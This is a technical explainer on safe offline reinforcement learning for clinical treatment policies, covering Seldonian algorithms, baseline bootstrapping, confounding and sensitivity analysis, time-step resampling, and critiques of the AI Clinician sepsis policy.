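A policy can raise the average return and still cause more of a particular harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, therefore let the user define one or more harms and set a permitted error probability for each. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

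Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the dataset, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g measures harm and is above zero when the harm is unacceptable. In the reinforcement learning version, g is the increase in average harm compared with the present policy. The user only has to recognize harm in a record, for instance by scoring a day −1 if it included a dangerous event and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then estimates which policies would make such days more common.

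If δ is 5%, at most one possible dataset in 20 leads the algorithm to return a policy that increases the harm. δ is not the share of patients who may be harmed, and the share of harmful policies among those adopted can be higher than δ. Suppose 100 hospitals each test a policy, and 90 of the policies are slightly harmful. If 5% of the harmful policies and 80% of the others pass, hospitals adopt 4.5 harmful policies and 8 good ones on average, so 36% of the adopted policies are harmful.

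### The simulated insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years, and too much can cause confusion, coma or death within hours. A common formula for the dose is

dose = carbohydrate in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

where CR and CF are settings that differ from person to person. With a CR of 10 and a CF of 25, someone who eats 60 grams of carbohydrate with blood sugar 50 mg/dL above target injects 6 + 2 = 8 units.

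Thomas and colleagues tried to improve these settings for one simulated adult. They used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for preclinical tests. The simulated adult ate three meals a day, random in time and size, and each day used one pair of settings drawn at random from a permitted range. The reward penalized the squared distance of blood glucose from 108 mg/dL at every minute, twice as heavily below the target as above it. The harm measure counted only the low readings.

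The researchers compared their Seldonian algorithm with a standard one that chose the policy with the highest estimated reward. Across 200 trials, the standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data. Zero failures in 200 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

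Months of data could be enough because the algorithm makes only one choice a day. Each day's importance weight therefore has a single factor, whereas in sepsis the factors multiply over a long horizon. It also helped that the algorithm chose from a short list of candidates and used a t-test. A real patient would have to accept randomly varied settings for months, since the algorithm can't evaluate settings that nobody has tried. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not a treatment ready for patients.

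A later tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, repeats the setup on an open simulator. When the algorithm could choose a range of settings of any size, it shrank the range until only a few days of data fell within it. The developers solved this by fixing the new range's area at a third of the original.

### Copying current practice where records are rare

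Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, limit how far the new policy can depart from the behaviour policy during learning. Their method counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the behaviour policy. It gives all the remaining probability to the best action whose count reaches the threshold.

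Suppose 60 similar patients received one of three doses, and N is 10:

| Dose | Patients | Survived | Doctors' probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 28 (78%) | 60% | 0% |
| B | 18 | 15 (83%) | 30% | 90% |
| C | 6 | 6 (100%) | 10% | 10% |

Ordinary Q-learning would give everyone dose C based on six patients. Conservative Q-learning would lower C's estimated value, but this method keeps the estimate and restricts the policy. A program that followed the resulting policy literally would pick C at random for one patient in ten.

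For finite lists of X states and A actions, Laroche and colleagues start from a known result. Ordinary learning loses at most ζ compared with current practice, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every pair has at least this many records:

N = 8 V_max² / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) × ln( 2 × X × A × 2^X / δ )

V_max is the largest possible return. They then prove a similar guarantee when some pairs fall short and the method copies the doctors there. In that case,

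ζ = 4 V_max / (1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2 × X × A × 2^X / δ ) ) − estimated improvement

The developer can choose N freely, but a small N makes ζ large. One of the paper's tests uses a grid with 25 states and four actions, where no return exceeds 1. With N = 10, γ = 0.95 and δ = 5%, the first term of ζ is about 181, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

The evidence for small thresholds comes from experiments on 100,000 randomly generated datasets, which measured the average result in the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning sometimes did far worse than the original policy, even with large datasets, because a few rare actions had looked good by chance. The new method did better than the original policy in nearly every setting. A variant that is also allowed to use rare actions less often than the original policy does performed better still, but the proof does not cover it.

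### The test on sepsis records

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to several rewards and requires the new policy to do at least as well as the doctors on each one. It builds on *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which replaces the strict threshold with a limited budget for departing from current practice. Departures use up more of the budget where records are rare.

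They grouped measurements from 20,954 patients into 750 states and allowed 25 dose combinations. With these numbers, the formula for N requires about 17 billion records of each state-dose pair if V_max is 1, the permitted loss is 0.05, γ is 0.99 and δ is 5%. Even at 18 decisions per patient, the average pair would have about 20 records, so a hospital that used the formula to set its threshold would get its doctors' policy back unchanged.

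One reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. A second reward subtracted 10 whenever the policy chose a pair that occurred fewer than ten times in the training records. The table gives doubly robust estimates, averaged over ten random splits of the data. A lower rare-treatment penalty is better.

| Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
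| Maximize survival, no safeguard | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Maximize survival, soft bootstrapping | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Maximize survival, importance-sampling test | 65.95 | 13.4 |
| Weight both rewards equally, soft bootstrapping | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The importance-sampling test is a version of the 2015 method. Its survival return was 65.95 in all ten splits. The clinicians had the same return in another of the paper's experiments, so the method probably output the clinicians' policy. Soft bootstrapping improved on the clinicians by 1.3 points, equivalent to less than one percentage point of survival.

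The two highest scores are hard to believe. If the evaluation used the same discount factor of 0.99, a patient who survives a stay of 13 decisions contributes only about 89 points. With stays of that length, a policy could not average 97.7, and it would have to save nearly every patient to average 86.8. The theorem does not resolve this doubt, because it allows a loss of up to 10,000 points times the budget, which is 100 points at 0.01, the smallest budget in the paper's simulated tests.

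The safeguards made the recommendations less extreme. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. The policy without safeguards recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those states, compared with 93 for the policy that weighted both rewards equally. Satija and colleagues caution that they are not claiming their policies are ready for intensive care.

### Neural networks

With continuous measurements, almost no state occurs twice, so a neural version needs a substitute for the count. Laroche and colleagues add up the similarity between the present state and each recorded state with the same action. In a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, an ordinary deep Q-network did worse on average than the original policy, while their version did better. With a threshold of at least 8, their version also did better in the worst 10% of runs. The proof covers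 only finite sets of states. For hospital patients, the developer would also have to decide which differences between patients matter.

Sun's 2025 sepsis study uses a related neural method, batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out any action whose estimated probability under the doctors' policy is below a threshold. This is a weaker safeguard than a minimum count, because an action with a 1% probability would have about 1,000 records among 100,000 similar patients but only about two among 200. The study evaluates the policies by weighted importance sampling and reports the effective sample size, but the learning method has no test that returns "no solution found".

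### Small changes and wrong assumptions

Policies that resemble current practice are the easiest to approve with these methods. Jiang and Xie point out that importance weights stay manageable over H decisions if no action becomes more than about 1 + 1/H times as likely as it is under current practice. With 18 decisions, a dose that doctors now give half the time could be given about 53% of the time. A hospital could make larger changes through a series of small ones, but it would have to treat patients under each intermediate policy and collect enough records to test the next.

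The error probability also depends on assumptions that the test does not check. Importance sampling requires the true probabilities with which doctors chose each treatment. The bound requires independent samples, such as separate courses of treatment, which a fund with a single price history does not have. Thomas and colleagues add that their guarantees are only approximate if the process changes over time, which they say is why companies often retrain advertising policies daily.

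When records are confounded, more data can make it more likely that a worse policy is accepted. Suppose 80% of patients survive under current practice and 78% would survive under the new policy, but sicker patients more often received doses the new policy would not choose, so the estimate for the new policy centres on 83%. In a small sample, the lower confidence limit is probably below 80%, and the hospital keeps its present policy. As records accumulate, the limit rises towards 83%, and the probability of accepting the worse policy approaches 100% instead of staying below 5%.

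## How hospital records can make a policy look better than it is

In the last example, the hospital accepted a worse policy because sicker patients had received different doses. Statisticians call this distortion confounding, and it arises when a factor influences both a patient's treatment and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that this factor may be too expensive or even impossible to record. A learned policy then has to choose using only the recorded information, although the doctors who made the records knew more.

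### A useless drug that looks harmful

Suppose a drug has no effect, and doctors give it mostly to patients who are severely ill:

| Patients | Given the drug | Survived | Not given it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All | 500 | 330 (66%) | 500 | 420 (84%) |

The drug makes no difference in either severe or mild cases. If the records omit severity, an analyst has only the bottom row, where the drug seems to lower survival by 18 percentage points.

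Off-policy evaluation has the same problem. Half the patients did not get the drug, so importance sampling gives each of them a weight of 2 and estimates that 84% of patients would survive under a policy that never uses the drug. Actual survival under that policy would be 75%, the same as under current practice, so the estimated nine-point improvement is false.

The new policy could even do harm. If the drug raised every patient's chance of survival by five points, 71% of treated patients would survive, still below the 84% for untreated patients. The evaluation would therefore score withholding the drug higher, although this would lower overall survival from 77.5% to 75%.

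*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes what intensive-care records leave out. Doctors form impressions by looking at patients and talking to them, but seldom enter these as data. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so their other illnesses may be missing. Such gaps can confound estimates of how well a treatment works. For instance, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. If patients with undiagnosed heart failure also die more often, early antibiotics look more effective than they are.

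### Small differences at every decision

Namkoong and colleagues show that when hidden causes affect every decision, even weak ones can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose half of all patients are frail, and the records do not show which ones. The survival rate is 60% for frail patients and 90% for the others. At each decision, doctors give a useless drug to 55% of the frail patients and 45% of the others.

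A policy that never gives the drug would leave survival at 75%. Importance sampling evaluates this policy from the patients who never received the drug, and each further decision removes slightly more frail patients from that group:

| Decisions | Frail patients in the matching group | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 27% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 12% | 86.4% |
| 18 | 3% | 89.2% |

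The error is small enough to ignore for one decision, but over the 18 decisions in a sepsis record it grows to 14 percentage points, far more than any plausible benefit from better dosing. The estimate cannot rise above 90% in this example, but the odds that a patient whose recorded treatment matches the policy is frail fall by 18% with each decision.

### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst cannot measure a cause that is missing from the records, but can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. A common measure of this strength is Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which the hidden cause can change the odds of receiving a treatment among patients whose records look the same. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the example with frail patients, the odds of treatment are 55 to 45 for one group and 45 to 55 for the other, so Γ is about 1.5.

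The calculation is simplest for a single decision. In the example with the useless drug, the analyst knows that 84% of the 500 untreated patients survived, but not how many of the 500 treated patients would have survived without the drug. If Γ is 1, their survival rate without the drug would also be 84%, or odds of 5.25 to 1. If Γ is 2, the odds could be as low as half that, which is a survival rate of 72% and would bring the average over both groups down to 78%.

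| Γ | Lowest possible survival if nobody gets the drug |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 2.7 | 75% |
| 4 | 70% |

At a Γ of 2.7, the lower end of the range falls to 75%, the survival rate under current practice, so a hidden cause of that strength could account for the whole improvement. This assumes the worst case, in which the hidden cause predicts exactly who will survive. Severity predicts survival less well, so it has to affect treatment more strongly to produce the same bias, and in the example it changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 16.

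The records cannot show the true value of Γ, so doctors have to judge whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until more data resolve the confounding. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests using a policy only when the lower end of its range exceeds a set threshold.

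For a series of decisions, the range is more useful when the hidden cause affects fewer of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that Namkoong and colleagues could still tell policies apart at a Γ above 5 when the hidden cause affected only one decision. When the hidden cause affected every decision, the ranges were uninformative at a Γ of only about 1.5.

In a sepsis example, Namkoong and colleagues use simulated patients to compare policies that differ only in whether they give antibiotics on arrival. They assume that doctors then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. That assumption is harder to defend for fluids and vasopressors, since doctors disagree on the doses and keep adjusting them at the bedside.

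Analysts can also check whether reweighting makes patients who received different treatments similar in age, blood pressure and other recorded measurements. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied such checks to offline reinforcement learning for treatment. They concluded that existing studies have a high risk of bias, or that the checks are inadequate for these studies, or both, and that either way nobody can conclude the studies are statistically robust. Even if a study passed the checks, the patients could still differ in ways the hospital never recorded.

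### A study of 44,894 stroke patients

Kihun Rhee's *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026) examines an apparent improvement that disappeared under further analysis. Rhee used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions at 20 hospitals and kept 44,894 that came after a 2018 change in national guidelines. The policy made two choices, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, each among six options that ranged from no preventive drugs to two anti-clotting drugs.

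Rhee first compared five families of algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, using the same reward for all of them. None showed an improvement over the doctors. Rhee then kept one version of conservative Q-learning and varied the reward, trying 14 designs in all.

The standard reward depended mainly on disability three months after the stroke, measured from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with separate terms for death and for a very good recovery. Another version added a penalty if the patient worsened markedly within 72 hours. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts known on admission, and rewarded only the difference between actual and predicted disability. A similar correction removed the predictable part of early worsening.

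The table gives the difference between the learned policy and the doctors, estimated by fitted Q-evaluation:

| Final outcome | Early worsening | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | No penalty | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Uncorrected | Uncorrected penalty | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Corrected | No penalty | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Corrected | Uncorrected penalty | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
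| Corrected | Corrected penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

The largest improvement was 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), but with both corrections it fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167, so even the uncorrected improvement was only 0.06 of a point. The p-values probably understate the uncertainty because they come from 15 evaluations that reuse the same patients, although Rhee reports that the uncorrected improvement also passed stricter tests.

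The same happened with disability after one year, in 35,744 patients. The improvement fell from 0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after the correction.

### Why the improvement disappeared

Rhee attributes the false improvement to "reward-embedded confounding". Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and end up more disabled, so a reward based on disability largely measures how ill they were on arrival. Information known at admission explained 70% of the variation in disability.

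Suppose a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted disability score of 4 and ends at 3, while a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 1. Without the terms for death and very good recovery, the uncorrected reward is −0.50 for the severe case and −0.17 for the mild one, so the mild case scores higher even though only the severe patient recovered better than predicted. The corrected rewards are +0.17 for the severe case and 0 for the mild one.

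This explanation is incomplete. Subtracting a prediction made on admission shifts the value of both policies by the same amount for the same patients, so an exact evaluation would give the same difference between the policies before and after the subtraction.

Several other things could have changed the result. The fitted networks may have been too inaccurate to separate prognosis from the effect of treatment. The prediction used 743 facts, while the policy's state contained 421, so the correction may have removed confounding by facts missing from the state. The corrected reward also dropped the separate terms for death and very good recovery, and each reward produced a new policy. The study shows that the improvement was fragile but does not isolate the cause.

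Analyses without reinforcement learning also found little benefit. When Rhee compared patients who did and did not receive statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), the same correction shrank the apparent benefit by 75%. None of the treatments studied significantly reduced further strokes caused by a clot.

The registry also contains a likely case of confounding by severity. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, those given anticoagulants seemed to have a recurrent stroke rate one percentage point higher than those not given the drugs (p = 0.019). Their initial strokes had also been more severe, averaging 6.8 on a severity scale compared with 4.2. Rhee warns against concluding that the drugs cause strokes.

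### A misleading E-value

The E-value is another form of sensitivity analysis. It gives the strength that a hidden cause would need, in its links to both treatment and outcome, to explain away a result. If patients on a drug die at RR times the rate of the others, the formula is

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

For a doubled death rate, E is 3.4. A hidden cause would have to make both treatment and death about 3.4 times as likely.

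Rhee argues that E-values cannot detect confounding inside the reward, and supports this with an E-value of 18.37 calculated for the improvement of 0.0101. A value that high would suggest that only an extremely strong hidden cause could explain the improvement.

E-values are calculated from a ratio of risks, so Rhee had to convert the difference in policy value by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so the same tiny benefit gets a higher E-value in a larger study. Other assumptions about the standard error raised the E-value to 35.79 or 302.43. Rhee calls the conversion non-standard and the result probably too high. A hidden cause much weaker than the E-value implies could produce a benefit of 0.06 of a point.

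### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned this experience into a checklist for studies of treatment policies:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation. If the value read directly off the learned Q-function is at least twice as high, do not interpret that value alone.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients. In this study it was only 94 patients.
3. Calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result.
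4. Repeat the evaluation with baseline prognosis removed from the reward.
5. Compare the result with causal methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the findings hold across subgroups.

Rhee reviewed three widely cited clinical papers, including one on the AI Clinician for sepsis, and none of them reports the fitted Q-evaluation in step 1. The overestimates described earlier were by factors of 5 to 131. In a calculation Rhee calls speculative, dividing published improvements of 0.10 to 0.32 by roughly the largest factor would shrink them to between 0.001 and 0.003. Dividing by 5 instead would leave improvements of 0.02 to 0.06.

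Rhee developed the checklist from this one registry, and nobody has yet validated it on other data. The hospitals were specialist centres that followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the recorded features barely changed, so the study provides little evidence about long courses of treatment. The correction may also have removed up to 27% of any real benefit. Allowing for that would raise the estimate from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still very small. Rhee, the only author, did the study as part of a job at JLK Inc., a medical AI company in Seoul.

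### Measurements from after the treatment

Hospital staff record events at irregular times, but most learning methods are designed for data at regular intervals. Researchers therefore divide each stay into windows and combine the measurements within each one, which can put events in the wrong order.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at 8:30. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure is 75 at 10:00 and 11:00. If the dataset averages the readings from 8:00 to 12:00, it pairs the vasopressor with a pressure of 68, although the doctor was treating a pressure of 55. A policy trained on this dataset learns to choose a drug from measurements that already include the drug's effect, which aren't available when a doctor has to make the choice. An evaluation on the same dataset contains the same error, so it can make the policy look better than it is.

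The usual remedy is to take the state from one window and the treatment from the next, as Sun did. But this can hide the reason for the treatment. Suppose a patient's glucose is normal from 8:00 to 10:00, jumps at 10:20, and a nurse raises the insulin dose at 10:34. With two-hour windows, the state for that decision contains only the normal glucose. The jump appears in the following state, so the insulin seems to have caused it.

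Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. They looked for high glucose readings followed by more insulin and low readings followed by less. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 after a low one. More than 70% of these pairs fell within the same window even when windows were an hour long, and wider windows made the problem worse. These results are about as expected, since two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour window 77% of the time and a four-hour window 94% of the time.

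Averaging can also hide emergencies. A dangerously low glucose of 3 mmol/L and a later reading of 9 average to 6, which is normal.

### What fixed intervals did in a simulator

These errors would matter less if evaluation could detect them. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had converted their data to fixed intervals and 45 had evaluated their policies only on past records. To measure the consequences, they used 30 virtual patients from a diabetes simulator like the one in the earlier insulin experiment.

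A program trained in the simulator acted as a competent but imperfect clinician. It adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, producing 10 million recorded transitions. The researchers trained three offline methods on the original records and on versions converted to ten-minute, two-hour and four-hour steps. They tested every policy on virtual patients who were not in the training data.

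Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, the two methods that try to improve on the recorded decisions, clearly beat the simulated clinician when trained on the original records. With four-hour windows, every method did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with the original records.

Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original records. On the records converted to two-hour and four-hour windows, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the clinician's for policies that actually did no better than the clinician. A hospital with only the converted records would not have known that these predictions were too high.

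The simulation may exaggerate the loss. The intervals between decisions were never longer than two hours, so every four-hour window merged at least two decisions. The intervals were also random, while real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The state included little besides glucose, insulin, meals and the time of day, so averaging may have destroyed a larger share of the useful information than it would in a full hospital record.

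The alternative is to keep the original times and let the length of each step vary. If Δt units of time pass before the next decision, the learning target becomes

r + γ^Δt × (value of the next state)

where r includes all the rewards collected in between. With ten-minute units and a γ of 0.99, the next state counts for 0.99 after ten minutes and 0.94 after an hour. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapted three deep Q-learning methods in this way. In test problems with variable timing, only the adapted versions learned the best policy. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

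### Choosing the length of the step

Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun lists, ten used only four-hour steps, a choice that most of them inherited from the AI Clinician. Sun's own comparison covered 18,377 intensive-care stays and steps of one, two, four and eight hours. To compare the policies fairly, the study translated each policy's doses so that it could evaluate all of them on the same data. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so the estimated values can be read as survival percentages. The doctors' value was 94.1. These are the results on one-hour data, with the more stable way of estimating the doctors' habits:

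| Step used in learning | Estimated value | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 to 97.9 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.1 to 98.0 | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.0 to 99.4 | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.6 to 96.4 | 50 |

Sun favours one-hour and two-hour steps, partly because the high value for four-hour steps rests on so little data. But all four intervals overlap, and when Sun evaluated the same kind of policies on four-hour data, their values differed by less than a point. The order changed again with a different estimate of the doctors' habits.

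Shorter steps keep events closer to their true order but reduce the effective sample size, which was above 300 for these policies on eight-hour data. All of Sun's estimates also come from data with fixed windows, which made fitted Q-evaluation too optimistic in the diabetes simulator. These estimates therefore cannot show which step length would save more patients.

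## Retests of reinforcement learning for sepsis

Many sepsis studies adopted the four-hour time steps of the AI Clinician, a treatment policy learned from hospital records. Other researchers have since criticized the policy in detail and tested similar ones, and its developers have replied to some of the criticism.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed the policy from 17,083 admissions to five intensive-care units at a Boston teaching hospital. They described each four-hour period with 48 variables and grouped similar periods into 750 states. The policy chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99.

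The researchers did not need a neural network because 750 states fit in a table. They counted how often each dose combination led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used policy iteration, which starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to the best action, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Raghu and colleagues, including Komorowski and Celi, had already published versions using deep Q-networks in 2017.

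Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model from different random selections of the Boston data. They scored each version's policy by weighted importance sampling on the remaining patients and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit. On 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units, the median estimated value was 84.5 for this policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. They concluded that the value of the learned treatment was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", but that the policy still needed clinical trials.

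These values are easier to judge as death rates. A patient who survives after 14 decisions, about the average in the Boston data, contributes 100 × 0.99¹³, or 87.8 points. At that length, a value of 84.5 implies that fewer than 2% of patients die. Actual hospital mortality in the second dataset was 16.4%, which gives about 59 points, close to the clinicians' estimate. To reach 84.5, the learned policy would have had to prevent nearly nine in ten deaths by changing only fluids and vasopressors.

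The simplest explanation for the spread of the estimates is that one surviving patient carried nearly all the weight in many of the bootstrap samples, which could also produce such a high value. In 2,000 samples, the middle half of the estimates lay between 84.3 and 87.7. A survivor with 18 decisions contributes 84.3 points, and one with 14 contributes 87.8. When the researchers delayed slow laboratory results by four hours, the middle half lay between 85.1 and 86.0, exactly the amounts that survivors with 17 and 16 decisions contribute.

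That is plausible, because few patients were treated as the policy recommended throughout. Doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. If agreement at each decision were independent, treatment would match the policy at all 14 decisions for fewer than one patient in a million.

The comparison also depended on how the researchers estimated the doctors' habits. When they evaluated a single learned policy against 500 different estimates of those habits, its lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit for only 66.4% of the estimates.

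### The dispute over untreated patients

In most of Komorowski and colleagues' 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this result pointed to a fault in the model or the evaluation. They noted that about two thirds of the patients had never received a vasopressor, and that importance sampling favours simple decisions such as leaving a stable patient alone.

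Jeter and colleagues then built their own version with one-hour steps, using data from 5,366 patients in the Boston database who had received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, or roughly 30% mortality. But the policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period.

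In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers replied that Jeter and colleagues had used their own model and only a small fraction of the original data, so the test could not show whether the original results were reproducible. Jeter and colleagues had asked for the original code in October 2018 but did not receive a link to it until February 2019. The developers also pointed out that the patient's own doctors had tolerated the low blood pressure for more than ten hours, probably for reasons missing from the records. A different model's output for one patient is weak evidence against the AI Clinician.

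The two sides partly agreed about the zero-drug policy. The developers accepted that importance sampling evaluates it only on the healthiest patients, those who received no drugs. They denied that the same problem inflated their own policy's score, arguing that their policy gives vasopressors more often than doctors do (30% of the time versus 17% in the second dataset). The higher rate shows that their policy does not simply withhold treatment, but the few patients whose treatment matched it could still be less ill than the others.

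The developers also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors chose it less often, so the records contain little evidence about its effects. When the developers simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' own policy, mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces average mortality under current practice, but not that it can predict the results of doses doctors rarely gave.

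Jeter and colleagues also wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as normal blood pressure. The developers answered that earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce survival. This is a good reason to reward survival, although a reward that comes only at the end makes learning harder. Both sides agreed that the policy was not ready for patients, and the developers called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

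### Changing one choice at a time

Jeter and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results cannot show which change mattered. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) varied the design of a deep Q-network more systematically, using records from 7,956 sepsis patients in the same Boston database. The standard version had one-hour steps, a state that summarized the patient's history, and a reward for reducing the predicted risk of death within 30 days.

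Because off-policy estimates can be noisy and biased, they compared how often each version recommended each of the 25 dose combinations:

| Change to the standard version | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave past treatment out of the state | A vasopressor at every decision, and much higher doses of both treatments |
| Use four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
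| Reward long-term outcomes | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum dose 40% of the time |
| Summarize the history with a different but similar network | Fluids more often |
| Change only the random starting point | Similar fluid doses but different vasopressor doses |

Lu and colleagues explained why a network learns to give more treatment when its state omits past treatment. Doctors give less fluid or vasopressor to patients who have already received a lot, and these patients tend to do worse. Without the treatment history, giving less appears to cause the poor outcomes. All three earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis had left out past treatment.

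They had no such explanation for the effect of the summarizing network. They compared two standard types, LSTM and GRU, and found no medical or statistical reason to prefer either. Switching to four-hour steps led to more high vasopressor doses with the LSTM but more high fluid doses with the GRU.

Among patients with mild illness (a SOFA score below 5), the networks were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the maximum doses of both treatments, but the networks rarely did.

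Different recommendations can lead to similar outcomes, since several doses may work equally well. Lu and colleagues also trained the networks with long-term rewards for 15,000 steps instead of 100,000, which may explain some of the difference in that comparison. But developers could reasonably have chosen any of these designs, so a hospital needs to know whether a system's recommendations depend on such choices. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations where policies from many designs agree, then having doctors and epidemiologists examine those recommendations separately.

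### Why training runs differ

A deep Q-network starts with random weights and trains on random batches of records, both determined by a number called the seed. Lu and colleagues cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018), which reported widely varying results from the same algorithm with different starting weights.

Small differences in estimated value can change the dose because the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose one training run estimates the values of two doses as 8.02 and 8.00, while another estimates them as 8.00 and 8.02. The estimates are almost identical, but the two policies give different doses. Training also uses these estimates to compute the targets for earlier decisions, so differences can spread.

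Lu and colleagues found that changing the random seed used in training produced policies with similar estimated values but clearly different vasopressor doses. Two hospitals could therefore train the same program on the same records, get similar scores, and receive different advice for the same patient. Publishing the seed lets others repeat a run but doesn't show whether that run is typical.

A developer can measure the variation by training the network several times. Suppose five runs give an average estimated survival rate of 82%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the method's average is then about ±2.5 points. With 20 runs and the same standard deviation, it would be about ±0.9. Reporting only the best of five runs would raise the result by about 2.3 points on average, even if the runs differed only by chance.

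This interval describes the training method. A hospital would install the policy from a single run, so it also needs an interval for that policy.

### Random doses as a test of the evaluation

If a policy that picks doses at random appears to do better than doctors, the evaluation is probably wrong. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues applied this test to ten sepsis policies. Five followed simple rules, one imitated the doctors, and four came from reinforcement learning. The 17,550 evaluations covered nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five training runs.

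The table shows some results for a reward based on NEWS2, a score that summarizes how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. All values are negative, and those closer to zero are better. The figures after ± show the variation between training runs. The doctors' actual return was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
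| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitate the doctors | −4.22 ± 0.41 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 ± 0.01 | −0.14 ± 0.04 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 ± 1.43 | −0.71 ± 0.05 |

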